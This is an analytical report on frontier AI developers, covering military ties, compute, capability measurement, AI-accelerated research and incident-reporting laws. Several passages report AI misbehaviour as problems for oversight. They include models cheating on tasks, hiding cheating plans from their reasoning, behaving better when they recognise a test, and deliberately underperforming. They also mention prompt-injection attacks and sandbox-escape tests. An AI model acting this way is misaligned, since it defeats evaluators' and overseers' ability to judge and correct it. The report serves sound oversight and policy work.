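Military connections have changed more than any other attribute since 2020. Under GCRI's broad rule, at least seven of the nine companies would now count as having them, compared with nine of the 72 projects on its own list. The type of connection has also changed. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later chose xAI's Grok for a system meant to serve about three million military and civilian staff. Zvi's *AI #195* also lists a new partnership between OpenAI and NATO in November 2026.

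Companies can reverse their policies on military AI, as Google has, so monitors need to keep checking them. When Google bought DeepMind, the terms barred military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise from its principles in February 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks.

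Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the model had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the model. Asking a developer may therefore not be enough to find out how a government uses its model.

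The Chinese cases are harder to classify. In 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms company, presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI. But anyone can use an open-weight model without the developer's help, so the vehicle does not prove that DeepSeek cooperated. A US official claims that DeepSeek gave China's military and intelligence services more than its open models. The US has restricted exports to Z.ai since January 2025 over its alleged contribution to China's military modernization. Z.ai says the decision has no factual basis.

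### Money, computing power and the gap behind the leaders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that the sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and that OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027. Anthropic raised about as much as Levin and Maas expected an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to cost in a year, although it will presumably spend the money over several years and not only on building AGI.

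Much of this spending goes on computing power, which is concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters in its data, and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of this total, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough because the institute thought its data covered only a small part of the world's total.

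Chinese and open-weight models have usually trailed the leading models by months. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimates are not directly comparable, partly because some open-weight models are American, and the gaps may have changed during 2026.

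If a closed model becomes able to help with a serious cyberattack in January and an open-weight model catches up in June, defenders have about five months to repair the weaknesses such an attack would exploit before anyone can use the ability. During those months, the closed model's developer can watch who uses it and refuse some of them. Estimates of this delay compare models that the public can use, so they understate the gap if the leading companies keep their best systems to themselves for longer.

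Open-weight models also tend to be easier to misuse. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published test results for many leading models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a test in which attackers hid malicious instructions in text that a model had to process. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against an open-weight model from the chip company Nvidia. A company that runs a closed model can add protection around it, but users of an open-weight model have to provide their own.

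### How good are the builders' safety practices?

Seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies for the Index, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and openness about incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, but none received more than a C+. Only Meta's overall grade improved from the previous edition in December 2025, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

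The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for preventing its AI from causing an existential catastrophe, its internal controls and its research on the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six failed. This is more worrying than GCRI's finding that few projects were active on safety, because these companies are at or near the frontier, while most of the projects GCRI surveyed were too small to be very dangerous.

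GCRI could record only whether a project engaged with safety, while the Index includes details of how companies do so. Five companies have published safety frameworks, but their thresholds differ widely. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is much lower, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the company has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

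The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have durable rules to replace them.

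The grades warrant caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organized in October 2025. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not, and three of those four failed overall. A company that discloses little may score lower because reviewers have less to credit. The reviewers also chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they agreed.

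Good practices do not guarantee good models, either. Gray Swan tested how often models cheat by scoring well on a task without completing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, although the two companies have the same overall grade. Gemini 3.8 Flash is smaller than Google's best model, so these results do not fairly compare the companies as a whole. But they suggest that anyone monitoring AGI projects needs to test models as well as read policies.

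### Which of GCRI's policy conclusions still hold?

In 2020, GCRI worried that companies might put profit ahead of safety, and its case for paying attention to corporate governance has since become much stronger. Six of the nine companies in the Index now answer to public shareholders, either directly or through a parent company. Those shareholders could lose a great deal if a company delayed its best product to make it safer.

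Fitzgerald and colleagues also recommended concentrating on the largest projects. That still makes sense if "largest" means the most money and computing power. The number of staff wouldn't distinguish a well-funded frontier developer from a brain simulation project.

University review boards have lost most of their relevance to frontier AI development, since none of the nine leading developers is a university. GCRI already saw a smaller role for them in 2020, when the number of academic projects was falling. A board could still stop a dangerous experiment at its own university, including one that uses an open-weight model developed elsewhere.

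GCRI thought open-source code would complicate any policy because people anywhere could use it to build AGI. Open weights complicate policy further because anyone who downloads them gets a finished model, without the enormous amount of computing that may be needed to train one from a project's code.

The conclusion about geography now holds only in part. GCRI hoped that the concentration of projects in the United States and allied countries would make it easier to agree on rules. Those countries still have the highest-rated companies and most of the known computing power. But three of the nine companies are Chinese, Moonshot is a fourth major Chinese developer, and Chinese developers are only about seven months behind. An agreement that excluded China would cover most of the frontier today but might not for long.

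GCRI also saw shared staff and friendly relations between projects as a basis for cooperation. Personal connections have not prevented rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Both companies nonetheless endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in the first half of 2026, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had done so.

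Finally, GCRI expected governments mainly to regulate private AGI projects rather than build AGI themselves. Governments have started to regulate these projects. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess what the model could do. GCRI did not anticipate that the same government would also be a major customer, with the Pentagon seeking fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's model.

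## What can be measured about an AGI project?

A list of AGI projects gives little idea of how far each has progressed. Five kinds of evidence can help: the computing power a developer uses, its models' test results, how well its models predict text, how much of its research AI does, and whether its designs let people supervise the AI. Outsiders can estimate computing power and test any publicly available model, but they depend on the developer for much of the other evidence.

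### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates training compute in two main ways. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, researchers can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Leading developers now rarely publish these numbers, so researchers often start from the hardware instead:

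training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the developer achieves in practice. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, as many as xAI installed in the first stage of its Colossus data center in 2024. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilization is 40%. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. A training run on these chips passes 10²⁵ FLOP within three days and 10²⁶ within a month, and reaches about 3 × 10²⁶ after 90 days. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

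Small errors in the inputs add up to a large error in the compute estimate. Many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. With the same chips and 90 days, 30% utilization at the ordinary speed gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while 50% utilization at double speed gives 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Power use provides a rough check on the number of chips. A chip of this kind needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Epoch AI tracks the power of large data centers, partly from permits and satellite images. But power use alone doesn't show whether a data center is being used to train one large model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions.

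Measuring compute can also fail to explain why a project's pace changes. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the twofold acceleration it found at Anthropic. Someone who only counted Anthropic's chips would probably have missed the acceleration.

Several laws use a compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, to decide which models to cover. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to train an equally capable model. The table shows what it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today if efficiency improves threefold or tenfold a year, the two rates in Cunningham and colleagues' analysis. The chip counts assume that training takes 29 days, with the same chips and utilization as before.

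| Years from now | FLOP at threefold a year | Chips | FLOP at tenfold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 10²³ | 100 |

Even at the slower rate, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below both thresholds. A developer could get below them sooner by training a small model on the answers of a large one. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to deal with many more projects, most of them far behind the leaders. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find the projects that will reach a dangerous ability first, since they usually need the most computing power, but it works poorly for finding everyone who can copy that ability a few years later.

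### Tests of capability

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 12 hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours or could replace an employee for a day and a half.

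The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's time horizon estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. More recently it has doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year.

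The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure is only illustrative, because METR's data can't support an estimate so far from the middle of the curve. But a system that has to get every step right, as an AI trying to evade its developers might, would manage much shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests.

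The tests are also running out of hard tasks. To locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. If a suite has only ten very long tasks and a model solves eight, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If a better model solved all ten, the suite couldn't measure its upper limit.

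Even people who work with these tests find progress hard to predict. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, after joining METR, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because METR had guessed how long people would need for many of the longest tasks instead of measuring it.

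METR added harder tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) assesses publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

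Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because METR's programming tasks differ from ordinary work in other ways. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores the tasks, that they involve no other people or AI agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes. He also criticizes METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people on the tasks. If those people are unusually fast or slow, every horizon shifts, although the growth rate may change very little.

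The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. Someone worried about AI that improves itself might care more about the software score than the overall one.

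An index also covers only the skills its tests measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. But the evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. Zvi notes that Epoch AI's own reviews found severe problems in several common tests.

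Epoch AI has since tested six models on tasks from its own operations (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small organization with particular needs, but the tasks came from real jobs. Zvi had a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra in December, finding it intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models.

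Other tests measure one dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives models cybersecurity tasks and classifies them by how much experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that leading models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. One model had also completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Those results are now a year old. They could overstate the danger if the practice targets have no staff to notice an intrusion. They could also understate it if attackers would spend far more on computing than the testers did.

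### How well a base model predicts text

Tests show what a finished model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a paper by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that the company published in November 2026, proposes measuring models much earlier in development, by tracking how well base models predict text they have not seen before. Developers produce a base model through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

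Perplexity is lower when predictions are better. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% to the three tokens that actually came next in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, or (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3 = 0.92. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to geometric average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects another set of major new abilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier values.

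He also proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example with a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. When a better algorithm produces a better base model from the same computing power, the model's perplexity is lower, so this limit wouldn't become outdated as a compute threshold does.

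However, perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notices that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. METR's estimates changed enormously over the same period:

| Model | Log-perplexity | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 30 seconds |
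| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Close to GPT-4's | About 6 hours |

The time horizon grew about 90-fold with hardly any improvement in perplexity, mostly because OpenAI taught its models to reason before answering. A developer could have made all of that progress without coming any closer to a limit based only on perplexity.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a log-perplexity of 1.39. Another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, for an average of 0.69. Both gave the whole word the same probability, but the second appears to be twice as good. Measuring the error per byte instead of per token would fix this. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data and dividing text the same way. It reported 0.819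 for its MAI-2 base model, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of test data also matters. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, so they may not reflect other kinds of text. The amount of data is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this kind of measurement problem explains the graph's shape. Even with better data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As models get close to that score, a tiny improvement in perplexity might bring a large gain in ability.

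The graph shows a steep improvement in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to AI doing research. But he says AI has contributed significantly to the design of the newest models, and he thinks it is conceivable that AI will make a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic estimates that AI leads 26% of the company's research and development. This figure measures a share of the work, which may be very different from a share of the progress. Handing AI the easiest quarter of a researcher's tasks might save that researcher a few hours a week, while handing it the quarter that holds up everyone else's work might speed up the whole company.

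OpenAI measures how often its AI agents complete research tasks without help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that apparently complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

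These figures indicate much less ability than METR's time horizon does. By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, although METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for a model released in February. Naam argues from such evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizon charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

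His argument about the level is convincing, but the evidence on growth is mixed. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Even if real research is harder than METR's tasks, AI may not be improving at it much more slowly.

Measures of activity tend to show larger gains than measures of results. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but METR estimated that the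 company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was writing for himself, argues that the effect of growth in code on a researcher's total output depends on how much their other work limits them. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instantaneous coding can at most double the number of projects they finish. A much larger increase in code probably means that people are writing things they would once have skipped. Some of that code may be useful, but an eightfold increase in code doesn't mean that research output has grown eightfold.

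METR has also tried measuring research by its cost. In the volunteers' contest to train a small language model quickly, it estimated that each further 1% of speed took about $2,500 of human labor. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is the better choice only for smaller budgets. METR's estimates of this horizon for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, which people could have done for roughly $2,500 and $3,750. An observer could watch the horizon rise over time, though the human cost is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with only two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

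The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR found that, on the company's own version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR concluded that the acceleration was about twofold but said anything from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic's models would still have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

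METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the acceleration could continue as AI takes over more research tasks. METR found no major obstacle to this within the next 12 months, although its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

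### Figures that only the developer can produce

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this estimate without the company's help, because it depends partly on three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released. The company's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was an acceleration of 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that there was one sudden improvement and no lasting change of pace.

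In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version of METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important parts of the argument.

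The missing evidence matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at almost exactly this level. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal development closely. In August, it said it did not believe it had reached this point. Cotra thinks METR's report suggests that it now has. The published range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from the public version whether Anthropic has reached it.

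In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that much of Anthropic's evidence came from internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, none of which the public could examine.

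OpenAI has published more figures about its own research, but it chooses what to measure and when to publish. A company can have reasons to exaggerate its progress, such as attracting investors, or to understate it, such as avoiding new rules. An outside evaluator with regular access, such as one embedded in the company, could at least check that the company calculates its figures the same way each time. Anthropic has not published perplexity figures to compare with OpenAI's. Zvi suggests that US securities law may make it difficult for Anthropic to do so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its sale of shares ends.

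### Safety-relevant design

None of these measures shows whether people could keep control of the AI. To judge that, an observer needs to know how a system works and what the developer allows it to do. One useful sign is whether people can read its reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a person or another AI can look for signs of cheating or deception. METR tried this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning.

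Readable reasoning can still be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. In the same year, OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing about them. An observer therefore needs to know both whether people can read the reasoning and how the developer trained it.

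Behavioral tests have a related weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human raters and 50% for guessing. Those models are now old, and Pachocki expects newer ones to become better at recognizing both tests and training.

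A model's ability to recognize tests can make it look safer when its behavior hasn't improved. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehavior in only 2% of tests. If its successor recognizes 98%, they will see it in 0.2%. The new model appears ten times safer, although it behaves just as badly in real use. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or study records of actual use, but they need the developer's cooperation to study the records.

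A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators can check for this by training the model to perform well on similar tasks, which again requires more access than an ordinary customer has.

AI agents' autonomy is easier to describe than to quantify. An observer could ask how long agents work without human checks, what share of their actions anyone reviews, and whether they can reach the internet, spend money or change their own monitoring. METR's interviews suggest that AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though METR expects fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon. Developers can also test whether agents stay within their limits. In Anthropic's Siren test, agents are placed in 26 sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, with various temptations, to see whether they can or will escape.

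These facts can change without a new model. For example, a developer might give its agents wider permissions months after the last safety test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals, rather than assessing each model at its public release.

The security of a model's weights matters because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2024, RAND, a US research organization, proposed five levels of security for AI weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states even when theft is a top priority for them. A company can say which level it aims for, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it has succeeded, because publishing detailed evidence would help thieves and a theft can go unnoticed.

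## What must developers report, and has trouble come to light in time?

Outsiders depend on developers for much of the evidence about AGI projects, and several laws now require developers to provide some of it. These laws cover safety plans and serious harm better than near misses. In the best-known incident of 2026, the victim announced the attack before the developer knew its own agents were responsible, and it is debatable whether the developer then had a legal duty to report it.

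### What the rules require

The table compares three laws with two voluntary federal arrangements. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who or what is covered | What developers provide, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or others the European Commission names | Notice of the model and reports of serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Two weeks for the notice; incidents "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly |
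| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and model reports, to the public; critical incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes, through regular summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Similar to California, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yes, much as in California |
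| Executive Order 14409 | No published threshold | Access to models, to a group led by the National Security Agency | Up to 30 days before release | None | No |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | A promise of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal deadline | None | Left to the companies |

Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

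Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which the state can then check. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later. This works only if the important facts reach the state, and SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It includes four kinds:

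- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

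Only the last kind covers a near miss. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company could start using a new model just after submitting one summary and use it for almost three months before the next is due. The EU's rules mainly cover models that a company puts on the European market. Its code of practice also asks developers to assess risks during development, but a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the law.

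The penalties also differ. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company could satisfy the law without revealing much about how it actually makes decisions. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another.

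### Secret reviews and a voluntary accord

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a way for the government to examine models before release. But an executive order cannot by itself force companies to hand over their models, as De Mooy explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The White House has also decided to keep the framework secret, so developers cannot tell in advance whether a model will qualify for review, and the public cannot tell whether a review has taken place. Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

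Companies may still feel they have little choice, since June's order suspending Anthropic's leading models lasted 19 days. De Mooy accepts that officials should examine models that could help with cyberattacks, and that some test methods should stay secret. But she argues that the government could publish the abilities that trigger a review, as it has long published technical thresholds for encryption exports. She also wants a maximum length for each review, written reasons for any restriction, and a right of appeal.

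The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord might lead to better audits, but a company would not be breaking the law if it ignored it.

### Congress after the November elections

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later training. Developers would have to report incidents and submit to audits by licensed organizations. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could demand a quick hearing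 at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), published by Trahan's office. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

Critics objected that the July version would displace the state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that even Trahan's office expected the bill to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would let employees report incidents confidentially but, unlike an earlier draft, would not protect their jobs if they did.

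Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a new version that would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

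The new majorities don't make the bill likely to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Senators from both parties had tried to negotiate an AI safety bill before the elections, but Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled. Any bill that does not pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress.

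Other members of Congress have narrower plans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions one bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and another that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. The law firm expects divided government to leave the content and timing of any law uncertain.

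### California's proposals

California may act sooner. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released a report from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. It concludes that the state should set safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists many of its recommendations:

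- Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own.
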